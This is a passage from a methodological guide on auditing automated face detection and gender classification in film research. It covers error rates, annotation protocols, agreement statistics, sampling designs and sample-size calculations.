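The classifier in the first example mislabelled 20% of women's faces and 10% of men's. If the detector had found every face, the measured share of women would have been 34.5%, close to the true 35%. Of every 100 faces, the classifier would have labelled 7 women's faces male and 6.5 men's faces female, so the errors would nearly have cancelled even though more than one face in eight was mislabelled. But the detector found only 80% of women's faces and 88% of men's, which lowered the measured share to 33.0%.

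An average that is right because errors cancel will not stay right when women's share changes. Rearranging the simpler formula shows why:

measured share = e_M + (1 − e_F − e_M)·p

With these error rates, the measured share of women is 10% plus 0.7 times the true share. Films with a true share of 25% come out at 27.5%, and films with a true share of 45% come out at 41.5%, so a real difference of 20 percentage points shrinks to 14.

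Yeste and Rosso (2026) found this problem in practice in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*. They used classifiers to count how often party manifestos and news articles appeal to values such as security or achievement, and compared the counts with expert labels. When they set thresholds so that the classifier used each label as often as the experts did, the total was within 1% of the experts' total. But differences between texts from different languages shrank to 58% of their proper size. Differences between manifestos and news kept their size, which Yeste and Rosso attribute to the classifier making more false detections of a value in the genre where that value was more common. This second error happened to offset the shrinkage, and they warn that it won't necessarily do so in another corpus.

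### False trends

If the error rates stay the same from year to year, the measured trend goes in the right direction but is too flat. If they change, the software can report a trend that does not exist.

Suppose women have 35% of the face time in both old and new films, but the classifier mislabels 20% of each gender's faces in the old films and 5% in the new ones because the picture quality is better. Women's measured share would be 41% in the old films and 36.5% in the new ones, an apparent drop of 4.5 points.

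A fall of that size can hide a real rise. *Race- and gender-based under-representation of creative contributors* cites a University of Southern California study of the 100 top-grossing films of each year, in which women were 30% of speaking characters in 2007 and 34% in 2019. If women's share of faces had risen by the same amount, a classifier with the error rates above would have given 38.0% for the earlier year and 35.6% for the later one, and a researcher would have wrongly reported a decline.

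The same can happen in any comparison where the error rates vary with the thing being studied. In one simulation in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), systematic misclassification reversed the sign of an estimated relationship. A study of whether films with more women earn more money could go wrong in this way if, for example, expensive films are better lit and the classifier makes fewer errors on them.

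An audit that pools all the years will miss the problem. In the invented example, an audit with equal numbers of old and new faces would find an error rate of 12.5% for both women and men, and nothing in the results would reveal a false trend.

### Setting a tolerance before the audit

The tolerance is the largest error in the female face share that would not change the study's conclusion. To set it, researchers write down the conclusion they expect to draw and work out how far the share could move before that conclusion no longer held. They should do this before the audit, because once they know the error rates, they will be tempted to choose a tolerance that their models meet.

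How much error a team can tolerate in the measured share depends on what it wants to show. If it wants to show that women have less than half of the face time, and earlier studies suggest about 36%, an error of five percentage points in either direction would not change the conclusion. If it wants to show that its films, at an expected 40%, exceed that 36%, an error of four points could create the whole difference. A tolerance of two points would then be more sensible, to leave room for sampling error in the audit.

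The formula can be used to find which error rates keep the measured share within the tolerance. With a tolerance of two points, an expected share of 35% and a classifier that mislabels 10% of women's faces, the error rate on men, e_M, must be between 2.3% and 8.5%. A classifier with the same error rate on women and no errors on men would fail, because it would understate the share of women by 3.5 points. The team should repeat the calculation for the lowest and highest shares it thinks plausible, because the limits depend on p.

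Limiting the gap in recall between women and men does not ensure an accurate measured share of women. A classifier that mislabels 10% of each gender has no gap, but it gives a share of 34% when the true share is 30%. One that mislabels 20% of women and 10% of men has a gap of ten percentage points, but it gives a share of 34.5% when the true share is 35%.

For a trend, the tolerance applies to the change between periods. If the share for each period can be off by one point in either direction, the change can be off by two. A two-point error is acceptable for the rise of about 18 points that Mazières and colleagues reported, but it is half of the four-point rise in women's share of speaking characters. A constant bias distorts a trend less than it distorts an average, so the team needs separate error rates for each period more than it needs low error rates.

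Errors can change the ranking of films or genres if the error rates vary between them. Constant error rates preserve the order, as long as e_F and e_M add up to less than 100%. But suppose women's true share is 38% in film A and 35% in film B. If the classifier mislabels 15% of women and 5% of men in film A, and 10% of each in film B, the measured share is 35.4% for A and 38.0% for B. Mazières and colleagues found an average share of 31.3% for crime films and 37.1% for romances. They describe correction factors for each period but none for each genre. Nobody has checked whether the classifier mislabelled men's faces more often in romances than in crime films, but a difference of nine points could produce a gap of that size if women's true share were 35% in both genres.

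The measured share of women is hardest to defend for a single film, because a few actors supply most of the faces. Suppose a film has 2,500 detected faces, 1,000 of them women's, and the lead actress accounts for 600 of those. If she has cropped hair and the classifier labels her male half the time, the film's female share drops from 40% to 28%, even with no other errors. An average error rate for the corpus would not reveal this. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) recommends using predicted gender only in aggregate, to avoid conclusions about individual people. The example above is a reason to apply the same rule to individual films, unless someone has checked the labels of the main cast.

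## Deciding what the labels mean and collecting them

The error rates in the formula measure how often the classifier's labels differ from human ones, so they depend on the question the annotators answer. If that question changes, the same classifier output can go from overcounting women to undercounting them.

### What a reference label can mean

A reference label is the label that an audit treats as correct. In a film study it could record any of three things:

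- the gender that viewers perceive when they see only the cropped face
- the gender that viewers perceive when they see the person in the scene, with hair, clothes, voice and surroundings
- the actor's gender, as a database or biography records it

All three agree for most faces, but they differ for the two leads of *Some Like It Hot* (1959). Tony Curtis and Jack Lemmon play musicians who hide from killers by joining an all-women band, and they spend much of the film in wigs, dresses and make-up.

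Suppose an audit takes 100 faces from the film: 35 of Curtis and Lemmon dressed as women, 30 of actresses, and 35 of men in men's clothes. The classifier labels 20 of the 35 disguised faces female and gets all the others right, so it reports a female face share of 50%. Viewers who see only the crops label 25 of the disguised faces female, including those 20. Viewers who see the whole scene and go by appearance label all 35 female. (The numbers are invented.)

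| Reference label | Female share by that label | Recall, women | Recall, men | Error in the measured 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face alone | 55% | 91% | 100% | 5 points too low |
| Person in the scene | 65% | 77% | 100% | 15 points too low |
| Actor's recorded gender | 30% | 100% | 71% | 20 points too high |

A team that wanted to know what audiences see but checked its classifier against a cast list would adjust the share from 50% to 30%, when it should have raised it to 65%.

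The scene label also needs a rule for disguises. The audience knows that Lemmon's Daphne is a man in disguise, so an annotator who follows the story would label her male. Labeling by appearance in the scene suits the female face share better, because that measure is about who appears on screen. Annotators can tick a box for disguises so that the team can recompute the result using the character's gender. A study of which roles women get would need the character's gender from the start.

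Looking up an actor's recorded gender once labels every face of that actor. Dong and Wang think that identifying actors and matching them to biographies or character descriptions would probably measure disparities in film better than classifying faces, since audiences also hear voices and notice how characters address each other. But an actor's recorded gender can differ from the character's, as when Nancy Cartwright, a woman, voices Bart Simpson, a boy. Bamman and colleagues, who took the gender of voice actors from Wikidata, therefore also counted the pronouns on each character's fan-wiki page, reviewed conflicts by hand, and left a character unclassified if the pronouns gave too little evidence. Under their rule, seven uses of "she" and none of "he" are enough to classify a character as female, but six are not.

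An actor's name is an even weaker source. *On-Screen Inertia* (2026), a study of Hollywood casting since 1900, uses a tool called Genderize to infer actors' gender from their names. This method is practical for a century of cast lists, but it may label a woman called Alex as male.

The best reference for measuring the share of female faces is each person's gender as annotators perceive it in the scene. Adding labels based on the face crop alone helps explain errors. If annotators can't tell the gender from the crop either, a better classifier may not help, but a wider crop might.

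### A film study without reference labels

Schmidt, El-Keilany and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Computer Vision for Film Analysis*, ran a gender classifier on *Some Like It Hot* and four other films without collecting any human labels. They sampled one frame per second. The classifier gave each face a score from 0 to 1, with scores below 0.5 meaning male. The researchers then averaged the scores within each frame and sorted the frames into "female", "male" and, for averages between 0.4 and 0.6, "androgynous". Their table gives each class as a share of the frames with a face.

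| Film | "Androgynous" | "Female" | "Male" | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Metropolis* | 22% | 9% | 68% | 0.35 |
| *The Wizard of Oz* | 41% | 27% | 32% | 0.49 |
| *Some Like It Hot* | 28% | 21% | 50% | 0.41 |
| *Breakfast at Tiffany's* | 21% | 22% | 56% | 0.38 |
| *The Avengers* | 18% | 15% | 67% | 0.33 |

The paper's figure of 21.26% for the "male" frames of *Some Like It Hot* is their share of all the film's frames. Their share of the frames with a face is 50.4% (1,486 of 2,947).

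The "androgynous" class combines frames that show both a woman and a man with frames of a single face that the classifier scores near 0.5. For example, a frame with a woman at 0.9 and a man at 0.1 averages 0.5. Dong and Wang criticise the label for this and for the lack of any discussion of people who do not conform to gender norms. Schmidt and colleagues attribute the high figure for *The Wizard of Oz* to its human-like fantasy creatures, but the averages cannot distinguish a shot of the Cowardly Lion scored near 0.5 from a shot of Dorothy next to the Scarecrow.

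The paper also contradicts itself about which end of the scale is male. It says that scores below 0.5 are male, and then that frames with an average above 0.6 count as male and those below 0.4 as female. The table shows that the second statement is wrong. Under that rule, the 68% of *Metropolis* frames labelled "male" would have averages above 0.6 and the 22% labelled "androgynous" would have averages of at least 0.4, so the film's mean would be at least 0.68 × 0.6 + 0.22 × 0.4, or about 0.50. The printed mean is 0.35, so the researchers must have counted low averages as male.

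This arithmetic cannot show that the classifier gives men's faces low scores. *Breakfast at Tiffany's* stars Audrey Hepburn, yet the classifier labelled 56% of its frames with a face "male" and 22% "female". The classifier may have mislabelled her, averaging may have obscured her scores when she shared the frame with male co-stars, or the researchers may have read the scale backwards.

Before the audit, a team should rule out a reversed scale by running 20 close-ups that nobody would dispute, ten of women and ten of men, through the complete program and reading the scores and final labels. This takes a few minutes. If the labels are swapped, a classifier that is right on 90% of faces appears to be right on 10%, which is easy to spot. But one that is right on 60% appears to be right on 40%, and the team might conclude only that the model is bad at films.

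### Writing the instructions

The protocol in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021) adapts well to film. The Google researchers had annotators draw a box around every person in 100,000 images from the public collection Open Images and label each one "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown" from visual cues alone. The guidelines reminded annotators that norms differ between cultures and change over time, and that "No single aspect of a person's appearance 'defines' their gender expression." Example pictures included women with short hair. Such reminders matter in an audit because if an annotator and a classifier both treat short hair as male, the audit will count the classifier's mistake as correct.

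For a film study, the definition could read: "Choose the gender this person appears to have in this scene. Ignore what you know about the actor and what later scenes reveal." The annotator then picks "female," "male," "cannot tell," or "not a face."

Without a "cannot tell" option, annotators have to guess, and their guesses may lean one way. According to *Male or Female?*, experiments often find that adults mistake female faces for male ones, even when the faces are unambiguous. Schumann and colleagues' annotators chose "unknown" for about 40% of people, but those images included people whose faces were not clearly visible. The share should be much lower for boxes from a face detector. In the audit of 3,776 films, reviewers were undecided on 26 of 1,000.

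The team should leave undecided faces out of the error rates, since they have no reference label to compare with the classifier's. It should still report how many there were and how the classifier labelled them, because the software will count such faces throughout the corpus.

The label "Not a face" is for boxes around lamps, curtains and other objects, and counting these boxes gives the share of false faces in the formula. The instructions also need a rule for portraits on a wall or faces on a television within the scene, because the detector will count them as people on screen but most viewers would not.

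### Choosing annotators and what they see

At least three people should label each face, without seeing each other's answers. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used DeepFace to label 8,100 AI-generated images. One of them reviewed 50 of the images and agreed with DeepFace on 48. Gupta and Brown concede that the sample is small and that with one reviewer they could not measure agreement between people, but argue that only an implausibly large and one-sided error could explain their main finding, that 76.4% of the images showed men.

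An error of that kind is not implausible. DeepFace mislabelled most of the "unhappy" women in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, and Gupta and Brown tested a version of the same image generator. If DeepFace had labelled 30% of the women in their images male, a random sample of 50 images would contain about five errors, with about a one-in-nine chance of two or fewer.

When labels record perceived gender, Dong and Wang ask who is perceiving it. For films, the natural answer is the audience, so the annotators should resemble it. In *The Other-Race and Other-Species Effect during a Sex Categorization Task*, 16 observers judged the sex of Caucasian faces correctly 95.2% of the time and of Asian faces 90.0% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the observers' greater accuracy with faces of their own race. If similar annotators labelled a set of South Korean films, their mistakes could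 add several percentage points to the classifier's apparent error. *Male or Female?* reports that women tend to recognise female faces better than male ones, which is a reason to recruit both women and men.

*FACET* (2023), a benchmark for fairness in computer vision, drew its annotators from the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan. But a mixed pool does not remove every bias. Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues, in *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, had 98 people from seven ethnic groups rate portraits for warmth, competence and income. The ratings depended on the ethnicity of both the rater and the person in the portrait, and raters held some stereotypes regardless of their own background. The study did not test gender labels, which are less subjective than ratings of warmth.

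Annotators should not see the classifier's answer before they give their own. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI-suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. People who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to flag them. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. Labelling faces is a different task, but a reviewer who clicks through hundreds of frames has the same incentive to accept the suggested answer. Every answer should therefore take the same number of clicks, and the boxes around faces should not be coloured pink or blue to show the classifier's answer.

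Suggestions from a model can also keep people out of the data. In the original Open Images, an image classifier proposed labels such as "man" or "woman" for each picture, and annotators drew boxes only for the labels that other people had confirmed. When Schumann and colleagues had annotators box everyone, 30% of the images gained boxes, and the number of people labelled feminine rose by 32% and the number labelled masculine by 21%.

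Mazières and colleagues do not say explicitly whether their reviewers saw the classifier's label. If the reviewers did, the measured accuracy of 75% is probably too high.

### Ambiguous faces, children, crowds and creatures

Annotators can first look at the whole frame, with a box around the face. If they cannot choose a label, or if they disagree, they can watch a few seconds of the film around that frame, with sound. The team should record how much context the annotators needed for each label.

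Context is especially useful for emotional scenes. In *Angry facial expressions bias gender categorization in children and adults*, observers were slower to categorise angry women's faces, and anger seemed to make them more likely to answer "male". The evidence for a true bias is incomplete, because observers were already so accurate on men's faces that anger could hardly make them more accurate. Still, if annotators see only the cropped face, both they and the classifier may label an actress in an angry scene as male, and the audit will miss the error.

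The annotation form needs a separate tick box for children. The tendency to take female faces for male extends to newborns and children, and Schumann and colleagues set gender to "unknown" for everyone labelled "young" in the data they released. A film study cannot simply drop children, because the software counts their faces too. Annotators can label children from the whole scene, and the team can compute the error rates with and without them.

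In crowd scenes, the team should set a minimum face size in pixels, and annotators should label every face above it. This minimum should match the one the study applies to its detector's boxes. If annotators choose which faces to label, they will tend to pick the clear ones, and the error rates will come out too low.

A masked or heavily made-up actor is still a person on screen, so "not a face" is the wrong label for the Cowardly Lion, whom an object detector in Schmidt and colleagues' study often classified as a dog. Annotators can label his gender from his voice and the way others address him. An animal's face alone gives little indication of its sex. The observers who did so well on human faces correctly judged the sex of only 64.8% of chimpanzees, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People can still sort characters reliably by type, as two annotators in Bamman and colleagues'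 study did when they sorted 224 animated characters into human, animal and other, and agreed on 94%. A film audit can use the same three types to report its error rates for human faces separately.

### Measuring agreement

Three annotators choosing among four answers can give a face three different labels. The team needs a rule for this before labeling starts, such as asking a fourth person and recording "cannot tell" if that person's answer matches none of the first three. Mazières and colleagues had varying numbers of reviews per frame and describe no rule for ties.

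Agreement between annotators shows whether the definition works. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 faces:

| | B: female | B: male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: female** | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| **A: male** | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 90 faces, but two people who gave out the same numbers of labels at random would also agree on many. Both would say female on 0.32 × 0.30 = 9.6% of faces and male on 0.68 × 0.70 = 47.6%, which makes 57.2%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

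kappa = (0.90 − 0.572) ÷ (1 − 0.572) = 0.77

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but allows any number of annotators and missing labels, so it suits volunteers who each review a different set of frames. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Here 62 of the 200 labels are female and 138 male, so the expected disagreement is 2 × 62 × 138 ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.43, and alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.43 = 0.77.

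Raw agreement can be high even when annotators rarely agree on which faces are female. In a war film, two annotators might each label 6 of 100 faces female and have only one of those faces in common. They would agree on 90 faces, but kappa would be 0.11.

In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), three workers labelled the gender of people in images and could answer "unsure". All three agreed on 92.5% of the image regions, and kappa was 0.89. On film posters, *On-Screen Inertia* reports a kappa of 0.99 for automatic gender labels. Film frames are harder to label than posters, so a team should expect lower figures. The team can label about 50 faces as a trial, discuss the disagreements, clarify the definition where needed, and discard the trial labels.

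### How disagreement limits the audit

Annotators' mistakes limit the accuracy an audit can measure, because a correct classification counts as an error when the human label is wrong. If two annotators each mislabel a share *a* of the faces, independently of each other, they agree on (1 − a)² + a² of them. If they agree on 90% of the faces, *a* is about 5.3%, and a perfect classifier would score only about 94.7% against either annotator's labels.

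Labeling mistakes can also make a classifier appear to perform unequally when it does not. Suppose 30 of 100 faces are women's, the classifier is perfect, and one annotator mislabels 5.3% of each gender. On average, the faces labeled female will be 28.4 women's and 3.7 men's. Measured against these labels, the classifier's recall is 88.5% for women and 97.7% for men, a nine-point gap caused entirely by the annotator's mistakes. The labels also overstate the female share of faces, at 32.1% instead of 30%.

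Taking the majority label from three such annotators cuts the share of wrong labels to about 0.8%. The perfect classifier then scores 99.2%, and the false gap shrinks to 1.5 points.

That calculation assumes that annotators make their mistakes on different faces. If all three mistake the same angry woman for a man, they agree perfectly on the wrong label. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can also overstate quality when annotators have seen the same suggestion from a model. A classifier may have learned the same mistake, since people labelled its training pictures too. The gender labels in FairFace, for example, come from a two-thirds majority of crowd workers. Collecting more votes will not fix shared mistakes, but relabelling a subset of faces with the full scene and sound can show how common they are.

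## Choosing which frames to check, and how many

Labelling faces takes time, so a team can check only a few thousand out of millions. How the team picks them determines which error rates it can estimate, and how many it picks determines how precise the estimates are.

People who map land cover from satellite images also have to choose which labels to check. A program labels every pixel as forest, farmland or something else, and experts check a sample. The field's guidelines, *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025), require a probability sample, in which every unit has some chance of selection and the team knows that chance for each unit it selects. Checking only land near roads breaks this rule, as does, in a film study, auditing only the films that annotators happen to own or only frames with clear faces.

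### Three sampling designs

In the simplest design, a program picks frames at random from the whole corpus and annotators label every face in them, including faces the detector missed. The labels give the detector's recall, the classifier's recall and precision, and the share of boxes that contain no face. They also give an estimate of the female face share that does not depend on the models. This design wastes effort because many frames contain no face and only about a third of the faces are women's.

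A team can instead draw equal numbers of faces from each predicted gender, as Mazières and colleagues did. This measures the precision of each label well, but it gives no information about faces the detector missed, and the team has to re-weight the sample before computing recall or the female share. In *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change*, Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2013) write that equal numbers favour estimates of precision over those of recall and overall accuracy, and they recommend moving only part of the way from proportional towards equal numbers.

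In films, checking equal numbers of faces labeled female and male, instead of drawing faces at random, widens the interval for women's recall only slightly. Suppose a classifier labels 34% of faces female, 95% of those labels are right, and 3% of the faces it labels male are women's. Checking 500 faces with each label gives 95% intervals of ±1.9 points for the precision of female labels and ±2.7 points for women's recall. Drawing 1,000 faces at random gives ±2.3 and ±2.5 points.

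The third design divides the corpus into strata, such as decades, genres or types of film stock, and samples each one separately. Studies of change over time need this design. In the audit of 3,776 films, an even split over the four periods would leave about 125 faces labelled female in each. At 65% precision, the interval for each period would be ±8 points.

| Design | Measures directly | Main weakness |
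|---|---|---|
| Random frames, every face labelled | Recall and precision of both models, female share | Few faces from small groups |
| Equal numbers per predicted gender | Precision of each label | No information on missed faces |
| Strata by decade, genre or film stock | Error rates for each stratum | Needs many labels |

A team can stratify only by something it knows about every film. Release year and genre are in film databases, but film stock often is not. Each added variable also multiplies the number of strata. Four periods, five genres and two predicted genders make 40 strata, and at 50 faces each, the minimum Tyukavina and colleagues suggest, the audit needs 2,000 faces. Stratifying by period is usually enough, and the team can compute rates for each genre from the frames already sampled, with wider intervals.

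### Frames in which the detector found nothing

An audit that skips frames with no detected face also leaves out any faces the detector missed in them, so it overstates recall. The team can treat these frames as a separate stratum, sample them at a lower rate than the others, and weight the results to correct for the difference.

A weight is the number of frames in the corpus that each labelled frame represents. The frame totals below come from the 3,776 films, and the numbers of faces are invented:

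| | Frames in corpus | Frames labelled | Weight | Real faces found | Real faces missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face detected | 6.6 million | 1,200 | 5,500 | 1,800 | 120 |
| No face detected | 5.8 million | 400 | 14,500 | 0 | 60 |

Multiplying each count by its weight gives 9.9 million faces found and 1.53 million missed, so recall is 87%. The unweighted counts would give 91%, and leaving out the second row would give 94%. If the sample is stratified by decade or genre, the same weighting restores each stratum to its share of the corpus.

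Missed faces are probably not spread evenly over the empty frames. In satellite maps, missed patches of forest loss tend to lie next to the patches that the program found, so mappers often make the border zone around those a separate stratum. Tyukavina and colleagues give an example from Nepal in which 5 of 100 points in the border zone showed forest loss, compared with 2 of 100 in the next zone of forest and none of 100 deep in the forest. The equivalent in a film is an empty frame whose neighbour two seconds earlier or later contains a detected face, since the actor may have turned away.

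The usual formula for dividing a sample among strata gives more points to those with more varied results, so in the Nepal example it assigned none to the deep forest. That would leave the forest with no chance of selection, so the guidelines replace the zero with a very small number. A team whose pilot finds no faces in 50 empty frames should likewise keep sampling such frames.

### How many faces

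For a random sample of n faces, the 95% interval around a measured rate p is about

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 500 women's faces and a recall of 85%, the 95% confidence interval is ±3.1 points. Narrowing it to ±2 points takes about 1,225 faces. In general, halving the width of an interval takes four times as many labeled faces.

The formula does not include the size of the corpus, so a random sample of 2,000 faces is as informative about a corpus of 100 million faces as about one of 10 million, as long as it is drawn from the whole corpus.

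Comparing two groups takes more faces than measuring one, because both rates are uncertain. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the total number of samples. With equal numbers of women's and men's faces, it becomes

n per gender = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_F(1 − p_F) + p_M(1 − p_M)] ÷ gap²

where p_F and p_M are the expected recall for women and men. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap when none exists to 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a gap that does exist, to 80%. To tell a recall of 85% from one of 90%, the team needs 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 faces per gender.

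With only 100 faces per gender, an audit would detect that gap about one time in five, so a small audit that finds no significant difference is poor evidence that the classifier treats women and men equally. Singh and colleagues suggest that auditors who want to conclude that a model is fair might reverse the test and assume an unacceptable gap until the data show otherwise.

A small gap in error rates is sometimes acceptable because the female face share would stay within the study's tolerance. The sample must then be large enough to show whether the gap exceeds the largest acceptable gap, so the sample-size formula uses the difference between the expected gap and that limit. Showing that a five-point gap is larger than two points takes about 1,900 faces per gender.

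The best split gives more faces to the gender with the more variable results. If the classifier is 85% accurate for one gender and 90% for the other, this would need only about ten fewer faces in total than an equal split. But for a classifier like Face++ in 2017, which mislabelled 21.3% of women and 0.7% of men, about five in six of the faces should be women's.

The 3,776 films had about 0.8 detected faces per frame, and roughly 35% of faces were women's, so a random frame contains 0.28 women's faces on average. Collecting 680 women's faces therefore takes about 2,400 frames. Those frames also contain about 1,260 men's faces, almost twice as many as the formula requires. Because the extra faces make the men's rate more precise, about 2,000 frames would be enough to test for this particular gap.

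The 2,400 frames contain about 1,900 detected faces. With three annotators per face and ten seconds per label, labeling takes roughly 16 hours, plus the time to look for missed faces.

All of this depends on guesses about recall made before the team has any data. To replace those guesses with estimates, the team can label a pilot of about 50 faces per stratum under the final instructions, then repeat the calculation. Singh and colleagues warn that using a pilot to design the main sample can bias the result, and they recommend an estimate that pools data from the pilot and the main sample.

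### Frames from the same film

These formulas assume that every face adds new information. Two frames from one film often show the same actress in the same wig and the same light, and if the classifier mislabels her in one, it will probably mislabel her in the other. The design effect measures how much this reduces the value of a sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labelled faces per film, and ρ measures how similar the results are for two faces from the same film. It is 0 if those results are no more alike than results for faces from different films, and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of faces by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many independent faces would be equally informative.

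Bamman and colleagues labelled 3,700 faces in 100 of their animated films, an average of 37 per film. If ρ, the correlation between errors on faces from the same film, is assumed to be 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 36 × 0.1 = 4.6, and the 3,700 faces give about as much precision as 800 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval around a rate of 85% is then ±2.5 points, compared with ±1.2 if the faces are treated as independent.

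Their results suggest that 0.1 is a reasonable guess for ρ. Their best detector had an average precision of 83.5, with an interval from 81.0 to 85.9 that accounted for faces being grouped by film. That is about twice as wide as the interval for a simple percentage from 3,700 independent faces, which implies a design effect of about 4.2 and a ρ of 0.09. The comparison is rough because average precision is not a simple percentage. ρ could also be higher for gender errors, because one lead actress may supply most of the women's faces in a film.

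Labelling more frames from the same films soon stops helping. If ρ is 0.1, a film can never contribute more than ten effective faces, however many frames the team labels. The table shows what it takes to reach 680 effective women's faces from a random selection of films in a much larger corpus:

| Films audited | Frames per film | Total frames |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 |
| 200 | 17 | 3,400 |
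| 100 | 68 | 6,800 |
| 50 | Not possible | Not possible |

Satellite mappers have had the same experience. Olofsson and colleagues cite a European study in which a block of land 10 km on a side gave no more information than 25 random points, and they advise against sampling in clusters unless it saves a lot of money. Clustering can save that much when the team has to buy and digitise each film, but a team that already has the whole corpus on disk can take a frame from another film at no extra cost.

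The simplest way to avoid the problem is to label one frame per film, as Mazières and colleagues did. This requires at least as many films as the audit needs frames. If the study pools all faces, the labelled frames from longer films also need larger weights. At one frame every two seconds, for example, a 150-minute film contributes 4,500 frames to the study and a 90-minute film contributes 2,700, but each contributes one frame to the audit.

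In a small corpus, the team should take frames from every film, so that differences between films add no sampling error to statements about that corpus. Those differences do add sampling error if the team wants to generalise to other films.

### Resampling whole films

When an audit does use several frames from each selected film, the simple interval formula is wrong. A bootstrap can replace it, estimating uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the labelled data and measuring how much the result varies. Bamman and colleagues resampled whole films, which they describe as giving the most conservative estimate.

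*ObGynLongBench* (2026), a test of AI models on medical records, sets out the same procedure for patients who each contribute several cases. With 100 audited films, the steps are:

1. Draw 100 films at random from the 100, putting each film back after drawing it. Some films will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Keep all the labelled faces from each drawn film, and count them twice if the film appears twice.
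3. Compute women's recall, men's recall and the gap between them.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and sort the results. The middle 95% of the gaps form the interval.

If the team stratified its films by period, it should draw films within each period and keep the weights.

A bootstrap that draws individual faces instead of whole films would understate the uncertainty just as the simple formula does, because faces from the same film are correlated. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, describes the same problem with correlated rows. For one measurement, the researchers had kept only the overall rate for 670 model outputs, without the individual judgements, so they could not resample. They calculated the interval as if they had 52 observations, the number of different prompts. A film team can keep the option of resampling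 by storing every label with its film's name.

Films can also be related to each other. Nearly 47% of the animated films in Bamman and colleagues' corpus belong to franchises, and the four *Toy Story* films share most of their main characters. If sequels make up much of a corpus, the team should sample whole franchises.

### Small groups

An audit large enough to compare women and men can still be too small to measure errors for older women, darker-skinned women or films from early decades. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, give an example from a medical dataset of 5,000 patients. It included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, eight had fewer than ten patients.

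A random sample of faces from US films may include too few women who are not White to measure the classifier's recall for them precisely. *On-Screen Inertia* reports that White people held more than 90% of cast and crew positions from 1900 to 2010 and 88% of cast positions in the 2020s. If 88% of women's faces are also White, a random sample of 680 includes about 80 women who are not White, or 20 for each of four periods. At a recall of 85%, the confidence interval for 20 faces is ±16 points. Assuming one woman in ten is over 60, the sample includes about eight older women who are not White, or two per period.

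If the sample has too few faces of older Black actresses, the best remedy is to collect more. A team can use cast lists and birth dates to find films likely to include these actresses, put those films in their own stratum and take extra frames from them. Annotators still label each face by what they see, and the weights stop the extra frames from distorting the overall rates.

When the films contain too few such faces, researchers often drop the group or merge it into "other". Herlihy and colleagues object that both practices can hide harm to the people in those groups, and instead use a regression to estimate every group's error rate at once. For older women in films of the 1980s, the regression would combine the general effects of age, gender and period with a term specific to that group, which stays close to zero unless the data support a larger value. In their tests, this was considerably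 more accurate than computing each group's rate separately, especially for small groups. But with six faces, the estimate depends mostly on data from other groups, so if the classifier fails on older Black women for a reason that affects nobody else, the regression will probably miss it.

If a group has no faces in the sample, the team should report its error rate as unmeasured. Even if the classifier labels all 50 faces in a group correctly, its true error rate for that group could still be about 6%. Tyukavina and colleagues make the same point but give an upper limit of 4.5% for 50 observations. That seems too low for a 95% interval, because at a true error rate of 4.5%, about one in ten samples of 50 would contain no errors.

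Picking out the worst of many small groups exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose a classifier has a recall of exactly 85% in each of ten groups, and the audit checks 50 faces from each. Chance alone would put the best and worst groups about 15 points apart on average, so a report that named only the worst group would describe a problem that does not exist.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that every common summary of differences between groups is biased upward, including the gap between the best and worst group, and that an ordinary bootstrap does not remove this bias. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people, with a true accuracy of 80% in every group, and calculated 95% intervals for the variance between groups. None of the intervals from 1,000 runs contained the true value of zero. Their corrected method subtracts the variation that sampling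 noise would produce, including the extra noise from the bootstrap itself, and its intervals contained zero in 99.7% of runs. On real income data, the usual method showed clear differences in recall by race and by age, while the corrected intervals included zero.

To reduce this risk, the team should list the groups it will report before it sees any results, then report all of them with their numbers of faces. It should also use wider intervals. With ten groups, replacing 95% intervals with 99.5% intervals makes each about 43% wider and keeps the chance that any of them misses the true value to about 5%. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) offers methods for larger collections of groups, which can flag groups with large disparities or certify that disparities stay below a limit. If one group still looks much worse than the rest, the team should label a new sample of faces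 from that group and estimate its error rate from the new labels alone.

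## Testing whether women's faces are missed more often than men's

The gender classifier labels only the faces that the detector finds, so the detector needs a separate test. Annotators draw a box around every face in the sampled frames and label its gender, and the team checks which of those faces the detector found. As with the gender labels, annotators should work without seeing the model's output.

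### Matching the boxes

A detector's box never lines up exactly with a hand-drawn one, so the team needs a rule for when the two mark the same face. The usual rule relies on their overlap, also called intersection over union:

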